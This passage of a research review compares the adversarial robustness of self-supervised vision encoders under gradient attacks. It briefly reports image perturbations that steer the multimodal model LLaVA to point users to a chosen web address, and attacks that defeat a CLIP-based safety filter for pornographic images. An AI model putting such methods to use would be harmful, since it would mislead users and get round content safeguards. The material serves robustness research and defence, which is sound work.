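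SSP and the three variants of L4A together account for 63% of MoCo v3's lead in the universal mean. L4A targets the network's early layers, which detect simple features like edges. Supervised training may leave those layers easier to disrupt with a fixed pattern. But this can't be a general effect of training with labels, because SimCLR, which is self-supervised, does far worse than the supervised network under two of the L4A variants (about 8% against 26%). An attacker who wants a single pattern for every image would do better with FG-UAP, which targets the final layers and leaves the supervised network with 1.9% and MoCo v3 with 3.1%.

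## The view that the prediction target decides robustness

Whether an encoder learned from labels is a poor guide to its robustness, so some researchers have looked instead at what the objective makes it predict. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* that predicting raw pixels makes an encoder fragile. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that contrastive learning also does so, because it pushes every training image away from every other. Both papers propose a mechanism, so researchers can test that explanation as well as the robustness ranking.

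### Pixels against tokens

Huang and colleagues compared five versions of ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer with 16-pixel patches. Three were pretrained by masked image modelling for 800 epochs (passes through the training images), using what the researchers describe as the same recipe. MAE predicted pixels, while BEiT predicted tokens from the tokenizer of DALL-E, an image generator. PeCo also predicted tokens, but its tokenizer is designed to capture what a patch shows rather than its exact colours. The other two networks were a contrastive MoCo v3 and a supervised baseline. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained networks on ImageNet labels for 100 epochs and attacked the resulting classifiers.

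| Encoder | Pretraining target | No attack | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | C&W, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | matching view | 83.1 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| PeCo | tokens | 84.5 | 31.2 | 13.1 | 24.0 |
| Supervised | labels | 81.8 | 26.2 | 8.8 | 18.6 |
| BEiT | tokens | 83.2 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 21.6 |
| MAE | pixels | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

MAE comes last under every attack, although it beats three of the other four models on clean images. BEiT, which predicts tokens, does slightly worse than the supervised network under PGD, so the claim is only that predicting pixels makes a model less robust. Huang and colleagues suspect that MoCo v3 leads because contrastive training uses strong image augmentations.

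### Fine detail as the weak point

A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different frequency. Low frequencies hold broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies hold edges, fine texture and noise. Huang and colleagues reason that a network trained to reproduce pixels must encode fine detail that tokens mostly leave out. After fine-tuning, MAE still relies on medium and high frequencies to classify images. Adversarial perturbations fall mostly in those frequencies, so they reduce MAE's accuracy more than that of BEiT or PeCo.

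This is more plausible because MAE rescales each patch by its own mean and spread before predicting it, which removes the patch's overall brightness and contrast and leaves the detail.

Huang and colleagues tested the middle of this chain in two ways. First, they removed the higher frequencies from ordinary ImageNet pictures with filters of different sizes, and MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks. Second, they converted images to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, and computed the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each frequency. MAE's gradients were larger at medium and high frequencies.

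Both tests show a correlation. The filtering test involves no attacker and shows only that MAE uses fine detail when it is present. The gradient maps measure something closer to robustness, but perhaps too close to explain it. A large gradient at some frequency means that small changes there raise the loss, which is almost the definition of vulnerability to a gradient attack. The maps therefore show where MAE is weak, but not that pixel prediction made it weak.

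Independent work supports part of the argument. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, another method that predicts pixels. When they added random noise in narrow frequency bands, high-frequency noise hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3. But they report that BEiT behaves like SimMIM and MAE, and they attribute the difference from MoCo v3 to learning patch by patch rather than from the whole image. If token prediction produces the same reliance on fine detail, that reliance can't explain why MAE is weaker than BEiT.

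*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) qualifies the filtering result. On blurred images from ten ImageNet classes, a fine-tuned MAE's accuracy fell from 89.8% at the lightest blur to 80.8% at the heaviest. The paper didn't compare it with a second encoder, so MAE may still depend on detail more than other encoders do. On a wider set of distortions, noise reduced MAE's accuracy more steeply than blur. This suggests that spurious detail harms MAE more than missing detail, though random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

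The last link has a problem too. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that attacks work through medium and high frequencies in convolutional networks, but through low and medium frequencies in vision transformers. All five of Huang and colleagues' networks are transformers. The 2025 paper's advice concerns adversarially trained models, so its finding may not carry over exactly, but it makes a purely high-frequency account of MAE's weakness harder to accept.

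### Changing the target

MAE and BEiT differ in more than their prediction targets. During pretraining, MAE's encoder receives only a quarter of the patches, while BEiT's encoder also processes placeholders for the hidden ones. BEiT's tokenizer was also trained on a separate, large image collection. A better test of whether the target decides robustness would vary only the target.

*Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) comes fairly close. It reports on ViT-B/16 networks that learned to restore damaged images without any hidden patches. One sharpened images that had been shrunk and enlarged again (super-resolution), one removed blur, and one removed noise. A fourth, the paper's own method MFM, filled in missing frequencies. All had 300 epochs of pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning. These are their accuracies under the same PGD attack:

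| Pretraining task | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in frequencies (MFM) | 83.1 | 24.4 |
| Removing noise | 82.7 | 24.3 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4 | 21.5 |
| None, labels only | 81.8 | 21.2 |
| Removing blur | 81.7 | 17.2 |
| MAE | 82.9 | 11.2 |

A super-resolution network must supply the fine detail that its input lacks, yet it ends up as robust as a network trained on labels alone. This suggests that rebuilding detail is not enough to make an encoder fragile. The four restoration tasks also differ from MAE in their loss, which compares Fourier spectra instead of pixel values. But a spectrum contains the same information as the pixels, so hiding patches, or something else in MAE's design, seems at least as likely to explain its fragility. In ResNet-50s, the gap between masked prediction and restoration disappears. SimMIM keeps 2.1% accuracy under PGD and the four restoration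 tasks keep 1.8 to 2.3%, all below the 3.4% from training on labels alone.

Huang and colleagues ran their own intervention. They kept MAE's pixel loss and added a "perceptual" loss, which compares the original image $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in the features of a small pretrained transformer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} + \mu\sum_{l\in\{3,6,9,12\}}\lVert f_l(x)-f_l(\hat{x})\rVert_2^2$$

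Here $f_l$ is the output of the small network's layer $l$, and $\mu$ is 1. At 1/255, adding this loss raised MAE's accuracy under PGD from 1.9% to 9.3% and slightly raised its accuracy on unaltered images. This is the best evidence that the target matters, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But it shows that adding a different kind of target helps, not that predicting pixels reduces robustness. The new loss also uses a second trained network, and MAE may have acquired some of that network's features.

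The defence that gives Huang and colleagues' paper its title supports this view less than its results under PGD suggest. They sorted the training images into 1,000 clusters and learned one pattern for each. At test time, they add the matching pattern to the image's medium and high frequencies and combine the predictions made with and without it. This raises MAE's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 to 69.3%, while patterns restricted to lower frequencies raise it only to 2.6%. But AutoAttack cuts the 69.3% to 15.9%, so most of the apparent protection comes from PGD missing adversarial images that AutoAttack finds. The defence also raises the supervised network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.1% to 11.9%, although that network was not trained to predict pixels. And because they trained each pattern with labels on a cluster of similar images, the pattern may partly reveal the correct label.

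Some of MAE's fragility might instead arise during fine-tuning. An attack disturbs MAE's internal features much more than BEiT's or PeCo's, but only in the last three layers. Huang and colleagues think fine-tuning changes these layers most. They add that people usually fine-tune MAE with higher learning rates in its pretrained layers.

### The same encoders under AutoAttack

AutoAttack changes the ranking of the five networks and leaves them with little accuracy to compare. Huang and colleagues ran it both with a limit on the change to each pixel value and with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change.

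| Encoder | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | Length 0.2 | Length 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 7.8 |
| Supervised | 6.1 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| BEiT | 4.5 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |
| PeCo | 3.9 | 0.1 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| MAE | 1.6 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

At 0.5/255, PeCo falls from second place under PGD to fourth. MAE stays last, but the gap between them shrinks from 16.9 points to 2.3. At 1/255 no network keeps more than 0.4% accuracy, so none can exceed that at 4/255.

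BEiT and PeCo scored above the supervised network in the Euclidean results, the reverse of the first column. Euclidean PGD, with perturbations of length about 0.39, left all five networks with accuracies between 58.4% and 64.8%, and MAE was only 0.3 points behind the supervised network. AutoAttack lowered accuracy far more with perturbations about half as long, if both attacks measured pixels on the same scale. So the PGD attack was weak, and the near-tie is little evidence that MAE and the supervised network are equally robust.

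MAE's last place is thus more stable under a strong attack than the rest of the ranking. However, the networks being compared are all fragile, and they differ at budgets of about half a pixel level.

Huang and colleagues report one set of results at the usual 4/255, on two smaller datasets. On DTD, a collection of 47 kinds of texture, MAE keeps 5.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and MAE with the perceptual loss keeps 11.2%, against a chance level of 2.1%. On CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species, they keep 0.2% and 3.9%, against a chance level of 0.5%. The 11.2% is the highest accuracy that any network in this comparison keeps at 4/255 without adversarial training or a defence added at test time. It is hard to interpret, because the same kind of network keeps only 2.3% on ImageNet at 1/255, and a few broad texture categories may be harder to confuse.

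### Predicting features instead of pixels

If pixels are a bad target because they contain too much detail, a network that predicts features should do better. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict features. I-JEPA, the main version for images, hides large blocks of a picture and predicts the features a second encoder would give them, so it doesn't have to reproduce texture or noise.

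In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) attacked I-JEPA and three JEPA-style encoders made for chest X-rays. They kept all four frozen, trained small readouts on top of them, and measured AUROC, the probability that the system scores a random image with a disease above one without it (0.5 is chance).

| Encoder | No attack | SPSA | Boundary Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
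| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The attacks harm I-JEPA the most, but it is also the only one of the four encoders trained on everyday photographs rather than medical images. Both attacks work without gradients. SPSA, the attack that barely affected ordinary ResNet-50s, also has little effect on three of these encoders, even at a budget of 0.20 (51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The Boundary Attack starts with a large change to the image and tries to shrink it, and Mansur and colleagues allowed it only 80 queries per image. It harmed I-JEPA about as much as random noise did.

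These scores were also close to chance before any attack, so there was little performance to lose. The experiment included no white-box attack and no MAE or contrastive encoder for comparison, so it can't show whether predicting features makes an encoder more robust than predicting pixels. It does give reason to doubt that I-JEPA is robust as released, because even weak attacks and plain noise removed most of its small advantage over chance on X-rays.

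### Pushing images apart

Gupta and colleagues' argument concerns methods such as SimCLR, which push each image away from all the others in the batch, its "negatives". Gupta and colleagues use "false negatives" for those that show the same kind of object as the image itself. These methods push two photographs of beagles apart as strongly as a photograph of a beagle and one of a bus. In a batch of 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, each image has about 100 false negatives, compared with about one if there are 1,000 classes.

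The first step of the argument is that all this repulsion spreads the images evenly. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that with very many negatives the contrastive loss comes down, apart from a constant, to two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

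Here $x^+$ is another view of $x$, $x^-$ is a random other image, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. All feature vectors have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The first term pulls the feature vectors of the two views together, and the second is smallest when the feature vectors of all images are spread evenly over the sphere.

The second step is that evenly spread images form loose classes with little space between them, whereas supervised training can squeeze each class into a tight cluster. Gupta and colleagues' derivation treats areas on the sphere as distances, so it is a sketch rather than a proof, but their measurement on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the claim. The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class after supervised contrastive training, which uses labels to avoid false negatives, and 1.19 times after self-supervised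 training.

The third step, from loose classes to fragility, is the weakest. Let $m(x)$ be the correct class's lead in score over its nearest rival. If the network were roughly linear near the image, the smallest budget that produces an error would be

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1}$$

Loose classes make the numerator small, but the argument doesn't establish the size of the denominator, which is how fast the lead shrinks as pixels change. An encoder with narrow gaps between classes could still be harder to attack than one with wide gaps if its features change little when the pixels change.

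Gupta and colleagues tested the claim with ResNet-50s trained from scratch on CIFAR for 1,000 epochs. They used nearly the same image alterations for each method and averaged the results over five runs. The AutoAttack columns use a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary loss | 95.4 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
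| Supervised, contrastive loss | 95.5 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
| Self-supervised, contrastive loss | 92.7 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

The self-supervised network is the least robust on both datasets. The most useful comparison is with supervised contrastive training, which keeps the contrastive form of the loss but removes the false negatives. The self-supervised network trails it by 10.6 points with ten classes and 3.2 with a hundred. False negatives would explain why the gap shrinks, since they are ten times rarer on CIFAR-100. But the gap to ordinary supervised training is 4.9 points on both datasets, which false negatives don't explain as easily.

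They then tried to remove the false negatives without using labels. Their method flags pairs whose features are already very similar and loosens the threshold as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap with supervised contrastive training. This experiment intervenes on the proposed cause, and does so better than the evidence for the frequency account. Two earlier methods for removing false negatives reached only 14.7% and 15.1%, although both gave higher accuracy on unaltered images.

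The pattern is clearer in video classifiers. On UCF101, a set of short clips of human actions, a contrastive network called TCLR scored 75.5% without an attack, and a supervised network scored 59.4%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR scored 4.0% and the supervised network scored 12.6%.

None of these networks is robust. At 8/255, the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR, the supervised and self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks both score 0.0%. CLIP's loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, including captions that would fit the picture, so the argument should in principle apply to image-text training, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it there.

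### The trouble with MoCo v3

The argument runs into difficulty on ImageNet, where Gupta and colleagues attacked published encoders.

| Encoder | No attack | PGD, 0.25/255 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.71 | 28.22 | 16.16 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 74.56 | 32.61 | 17.34 | 1.89 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 75.34 | 11.73 | 10.81 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 68.95 | 10.89 | 4.41 | 0.24 |
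| ViT-B/16, supervised | 81.07 | 59.57 | 46.99 | 27.53 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 77.99 | 57.95 | 51.46 | 14.14 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | 76.66 | 39.89 | 27.88 | 2.42 |

These results fit the argument. The contrastive encoders, SimCLR and MoCo v3, have the lowest AutoAttack scores in their respective architectures. SwAV has no contrastive loss, but it forces images to spread evenly over clusters, so Gupta and colleagues expected it to be weak too. BYOL and DINO, which use no negatives, are more robust.

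Çağatan and colleagues say their results contradict this view. Among their ResNet-50s, the contrastive MoCo v3 was the most robust, while DINO, which uses no negatives and so cannot have false ones, was one of the weakest under attacks on single images. Gupta and colleagues had tested both methods only on transformers. The ranking therefore depends on the architecture, which would be surprising if a general rule about negatives held.

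The contradicting evidence is also flawed, because Çağatan and colleagues' PGD attack evidently missed many adversarial examples. For SimCLR at 0.25/255, they and Gupta and colleagues both report 24.3% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, so the two groups were probably attacking the same network in the same way. Yet accuracy under PGD was 26.6% in Çağatan and colleagues' test and only 10.9% in Gupta and colleagues'. Neither group ran AutoAttack on the MoCo v3 ResNet-50.

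Huang and colleagues provide a cleaner counter-example. Their MoCo v3 is a ViT-B/16, like Gupta and colleagues', and it has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of their five networks under all four budgets. The readout probably explains the difference. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, whereas Gupta and colleagues probably trained a linear layer on frozen features, judging by the 76.7% accuracy in their table. Fine-tuning with labels can bring the features of a loose class closer together, so the argument may apply to frozen contrastive encoders but not to fine-tuned ones.

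Çağatan and colleagues compared frozen ResNet-50s from three generations of MoCo, all of which treat other images as negatives regardless of content. Averaged over their attacks, the first version lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. They credit most of the first improvement to a small non-linear network between the encoder and the loss, and the second to a further prediction network and larger batches. These attributions are informed guesses, because the released checkpoints also differ in their image augmentations. But they suggest a gap in the argument's first step. The loss spreads out the outputs of the added network, but users discard that network before attaching a readout, and the encoder's features need not be spread out in the same way.

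## The view that no standard objective withstands a strong attack

A third view is that the rankings in these debates hardly matter, because every encoder trained without adversarial training loses nearly all its accuracy once the attack budget reaches 4/255. The rankings come almost entirely from budgets of 1/255 or less, which let an attacker change a pixel value by one level at most. The objective may still affect how fast accuracy falls as the budget grows.

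This claim is easier to establish than a claim of robustness. A weak attack can overestimate an encoder's robustness but not underestimate it, because every misclassified image it finds within the perturbation budget is a real error. If plain PGD reduces an encoder's accuracy to 0%, AutoAttack cannot lower it further.

### An early test of DINO

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) compared a DINO ViT-B/16 with a supervised network of the same design and size. They report using 3,000 random ImageNet validation images, although the caption of their results table refers to the whole validation set. Their smallest attack budget, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, was 0.001, or about a quarter of one pixel level. The next was 0.03, or 7.65 levels, nearly twice the usual 4/255.

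Under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.001, DINO keeps 56.8% accuracy and the supervised network keeps 47.7%, but a perturbation that small is lost when the image is saved. At 0.03, a budget that an attacker could use, DINO's accuracy falls to 0.0% and the supervised network's to 0.7%.

Even that lead depends on the choice of supervised network. Three groups attacked a DINO ViT-B with PGD at about a quarter of a level and got similar results: 56.8% (Rando et al.), 57.9% (Çağatan et al.) and 58.0% (Gupta et al.). But the supervised ViT-B/16 that Gupta et al. attacked scored 59.6%, slightly above DINO and about 12 points above the supervised network in the 2022 comparison.

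The one-step FGSM attack gives yet another ranking. At a budget of 0.03, it leaves DINO with 1.8% accuracy and the supervised network with 17.3%. PGD at the same budget shrinks that gap from 15.5 points to 0.7, so FGSM alone would wrongly suggest that training with labels makes a transformer almost ten times as robust. FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image remaining a good guide for the whole step, and 7.65 levels is a long step. The problem is clearer in the same experiment's results for a ResNet-50, whose accuracy under FGSM rose from 8.0% to 24.3% when the budget rose from 0.03 to 0.1. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack must have worked badly.

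Rando and colleagues also tried to make a frozen DINO encoder more robust by improving its readout. They used a small DINO transformer and an easier task with nine broad classes, on which a linear layer reached 97.3% without an attack. They then trained a head with three hidden layers on adversarial images, which they kept recomputing with PGD as the head changed. This worked at small attack budgets but failed as the budget grew. Their plots of the features suggest that it failed because the attack, at a budget of 0.03, moved images from different classes into a region where the head could no longer tell them apart. If so, the encoder had already lost the information, and no readout could have recovered it.

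Some of their other defences score much higher, with one averaging 87.3% across attacks, but these scores do not measure white-box robustness. Their evaluation computed the attacks against the original classifier and then showed the images to the defended one. An attacker with access to the defended classifier would compute new perturbations against it.

DINO's zero at 7.65/255 leaves the standard budget open, since accuracy at 4/255 could be higher.

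### Scoring worse than a coin toss

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested encoders at 4/255 on a different kind of task. Each question in NIGHTS, a dataset of synthetic images, has a reference image and two candidates, and the right answer is the candidate people find more similar to the reference. The encoder $f$ picks the candidate whose features have the higher cosine similarity to those of the reference, so it needs no trained readout.

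The attacker changes only the reference image. If $x_1$ is the correct candidate and $x_2$ the wrong one, the attack succeeds when it finds a perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\cos\big(f(x_{\text{ref}}+\delta),\,f(x_2)\big) > \cos\big(f(x_{\text{ref}}+\delta),\,f(x_1)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255$$

Croce and colleagues attacked four CLIP models, three transformers and one convolutional ConvNeXt, with 100 steps of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. The models' accuracy is 81.7 to 87.2% without an attack and 0.0% with perturbations of up to 4/255. Under the same attack, DINOv2 falls from 85.7% to 0.0%, and the original DINO from 90.2% to 1.1%.

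The result is almost the same when the Euclidean length of the change is limited to 3, about half the greatest length that a 4/255 budget allows. CLIP then scores 0.0 to 0.1%. It also scores 0.0 to 0.1% at 4/255 on BAPPS, an older collection in which the candidates are distorted versions of a small image patch.

Guessing would score 50% on a task with two choices, but CLIP can score lower under attack because its answer depends on the image. The attacker perturbs the image to push CLIP towards the wrong choice, and if a suitable perturbation exists for every question, CLIP scores zero. Relying on CLIP's features would then be less accurate than guessing. The attack has not erased the features' content, however, because with only two choices, anyone who knew that every image had been attacked could reverse each answer and score 100%.

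The task may be unusually easy to attack. The pictures in NIGHTS differ in details such as pose, perspective and the number of items, so both candidates can closely resemble the reference, and the attacker only has to change which one the encoder rates as closer. An encoder might fail this task and still recognise objects correctly.

Further training on the task hardly improves robustness. Croce and colleagues fitted a small non-linear head to frozen CLIP encoders, which raised accuracy to about 90% without an attack but left it at 0.0% under attack. They also tested encoders fine-tuned on NIGHTS with LoRA, a method that trains small additional weight matrices. Under attack, DINO scored 3.6% and no CLIP model scored above 1.8%. Combining objectives did not help either. DreamSim, a similarity measure built from the features of two CLIP-type encoders and one DINO encoder, scored 96.2% on ordinary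 images and 0.5% under attack, even though a single perturbation had to work on all three encoders.

### CLIP as a classifier, a chatbot's eyes and a filter

CLIP fails just as completely at classifying images. Croce and colleagues attacked three CLIP models that classify ImageNet pictures by matching them to text. The models' accuracy fell from 66.1–71.8% to 0.0% at 2/255, half the usual budget. Average accuracy on 13 other classification datasets fell from over 70% to 0.0%. They ran only the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, but the full set would give the same result because the other two could not have raised the scores.

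Passing an attacked encoder's features to a language model does not undo the attack's effect. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which both feed the features of a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 to a language model. AutoAttack does not work on free-text answers, so they built their own sequence of attacks. It first runs 100 steps of APGD in low-precision arithmetic to push the output away from several correct answers, then repeats the attack at higher precision on the images that survived. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA's score fell from 74.5 to 2.9 at 2/255 and to 0.0 at 4/255. OpenFlamingo's fell from 48.5 to 1.8 and then 0.0.

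An attacker can also choose the model's output. In one of their examples, an ordinary-looking photograph of a crowded street, with pixel values changed by at most 4/255, made LLaVA direct the user to a particular web address.

Croce and colleagues found a similar weakness in a detector that LAION uses to remove pornographic pictures from the huge collections of web images and captions it publishes. The detector is a small network on top of CLIP features. It flagged 99.6% of unsafe test images, but none of them after a white-box attack at 8/255. When the attackers had CLIP's weights but not those of the small network, they had to push each image's features towards those of 16 safe pictures, and the detector still flagged 28.2% of the unsafe images.

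Simpler filters, which label an image by its nearest neighbour in a stored collection, also keep a little accuracy when the attacker knows only part of the system. At 8/255, a DINO filter recognised 12.7% of unsafe images and a CLIP filter 4.2% when the attacker had the encoder but not the stored images. These scores are high for undefended encoders at such a large budget, but the LAION detector's drop from 28.2% to zero suggests that most of this accuracy would disappear once the attacker learned the rest of the system.

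### The families side by side

Çağatan and colleagues tested several transformers as well as ResNets, including DINOv2 and MAE, which they describe as neither consistently robust nor consistently fragile. That description reflects average scores over 34 attacks, which are between 43.9% and 45.2% for DINO, DINOv2 and MAE transformers of the same size. Under 40 steps of PGD at 1/255, these models score 8.4%, 0.7% and 1.9% respectively.

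The table below compares these results with the others, as percentages of correct answers. A blank means the paper did not test that budget, and "two-choice" refers to the NIGHTS task.

| Encoder | Readout | Attack | No attack | About 0.25/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 7.65/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classifier | PGD | 80.2 | 47.7 | | | | 0.7 | Rando and colleagues |
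| DINO ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classifier | PGD | 77.9 | 56.8 | | | | 0.0 | Rando and colleagues |
| DINO ViT-B | Linear probe | PGD, 40 steps | 78.0 | 57.9 | 8.4 | | | | Çağatan and colleagues |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Two-choice | APGD | 90.2 | | | | 1.1 | | Croce and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Linear probe | PGD, 40 steps | 84.4 | 48.6 | 0.7 | | | | Çağatan and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Two-choice | APGD | 85.7 | | | | 0.0 | | Croce and colleagues |
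| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Linear probe | PGD, 40 steps | 76.7 | 45.1 | 1.1 | | | | Çağatan and colleagues |
| MAE ViT-B | Fine-tuned | PGD, 40 steps | 83.6 | 45.3 | 1.9 | | | | Çağatan and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Text matching, ImageNet | Two AutoAttack attacks | 70.1 | | | 0.0 | 0.0 | | Croce and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Two-choice | APGD | 85.1 | | | | 0.0 | | Croce and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LLaVA, VQAv2 | APGD sequence | 74.5 | | | 2.9 | 0.0 | | Schlarmann and colleagues |

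These encoders keep 45% to 58% accuracy under perturbations of 0.25/255. No reported accuracy exceeds 2.9% at 2/255, or 1.1% at 4/255 and above. The many missing results matter less than they might seem to, because an encoder's accuracy at 1/255 is also an upper bound on its accuracy at 4/255.

MAE's results also show that one-step attacks can overstate robustness. Under FGSM at 1/255, MAE keeps 41.6%, compared with 22.2% for DINO and 14.2% for DINOv2. PGD reduces MAE to 2.7% after twenty steps and 1.9% after forty. Huang and colleagues found that AutoAttack reduced a similar fine-tuned MAE to 0% at the same budget.

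Newer encoders have not been more robust than older ones. DINOv2 was trained on over a hundred times as many images as DINO and is six points more accurate without an attack, yet it retains much less accuracy under an attack at 1/255. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but neither higher accuracy nor more data seems to make an encoder robust.

Universal perturbations also work on these transformers. FG-UAP reduces accuracy to about 1.6% for both DINOv2 and MAE and to 6.8% for the original DINO, though Çağatan and colleagues do not give its perturbation budget. ASV, another universal attack they test, leaves all seven transformers at exactly 0.10%, which is chance. Such identical results look more like a failed computation than an attack that works equally well on every network.

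### Where the evidence is thinner

The case is weakest for transformers trained with labels. The supervised ViT-B/16 that Gupta and colleagues attacked kept 27.5% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, more than any other encoder in the table. They did not test it at 4/255, and the 0.7% in the table comes from a different supervised checkpoint, at nearly twice the standard budget. AutoAttack would probably lower the 27.5% a good deal, since it took about 13 points off the same network's accuracy at 0.25/255, but a drop of that size would still leave accuracy above zero. But the supervised ViT-B/16 in Huang and colleagues' comparison kept only 0.1% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Supervised checkpoints clearly vary a lot at small budgets, and testing several of them up to 4/255 would settle the matter with little compute.

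The clearest exception at the standard attack budget is still Huang and colleagues' MAE with a perceptual loss, which kept 11.2% accuracy on textures. That result may reflect the dataset more than the encoder.

The objective can still make a difference when the attacker does not have the encoder's weights. Rando and colleagues made attack images for one network, with a perturbation size of 0.03, and tested them on others. Images made for the supervised ViT-B/16 left the DINO ViT-B/16 with 47.8% accuracy, while images made for a smaller DINO model left it with 12.5%. Images made for the DINO ViT-B/16 left the supervised network with 31.4%. The attack on the DINO ViT-B/16 may have worked much better from the smaller DINO model because the two share an objective, but they also share a training recipe, so the experiment cannot separate the causes. The difference does not matter for a public encoder,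 because the attacker can download the encoder itself.

### Why an average leaves room for an attack

The usual explanation for this vulnerability is that every standard loss is an average, with no term for the worst perturbation. A very harmful perturbation affects this average only if training happens to sample something like it, which almost never happens in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

The earlier linear example gave every pixel value a gradient of the same size, which is unrealistic. Let $m(x)=w\cdot x$ be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, for an image with $d = 150{,}528$ values. Draw each weight $w_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Now move every pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$, either in the direction that reduces the lead or at random. The worst effect and the typical (root-mean-square) random effect are:

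$$\underbrace{\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\sigma\,d\sqrt{2/\pi}}_{\text{worst signs}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{d}}_{\text{random signs}}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ appears because that is the average size of a normal variable with standard deviation 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

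$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 150{,}528}{\pi}} \approx 310$$

With $\sigma=1$ and a budget of 4/255, the worst perturbation moves the lead by about 1,884 and a random one by about 6. (The ratio is lower than the earlier 388 because some pixels now contribute less to the attack.)

Suppose random noise of 4/255 typically changes the lead by 1%. Such noise would practically never change the answer, and a developer who tested for it would call the network very stable. The worst perturbation of the same size would change the lead by 310%. An attacker needs only 100%, so a budget of about 1.3/255 would be enough. To withstand 4/255, the network would need random noise of that size to typically change the lead by less than a third of one percent.

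Adding noise to the training images does not close this gap. Take a squared-error loss and write $r$ for the error on the original image. Averaging over random signs gives the left expression below, and taking the worst signs, as adversarial training tries to do, gives the right one:

$$r^2 + \varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2 \qquad\qquad \Big(|r| + \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2$$

Noise discourages large weights, but only through the sum of their squares, which can be very small even when the sum of their absolute values is very large. Random noise would have to change every value in the image by about 1,240 levels to move the output as far as the 4/255 attack does, but each value has only 256 possible levels.

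Random crops and colour changes are larger than this noise, but they cover few directions, because a few numbers, such as the position of the crop and the strength of the colour shift, describe each altered view. Self-distillation teaches the encoder to ignore these kinds of changes, but an attacker can use any other kind.

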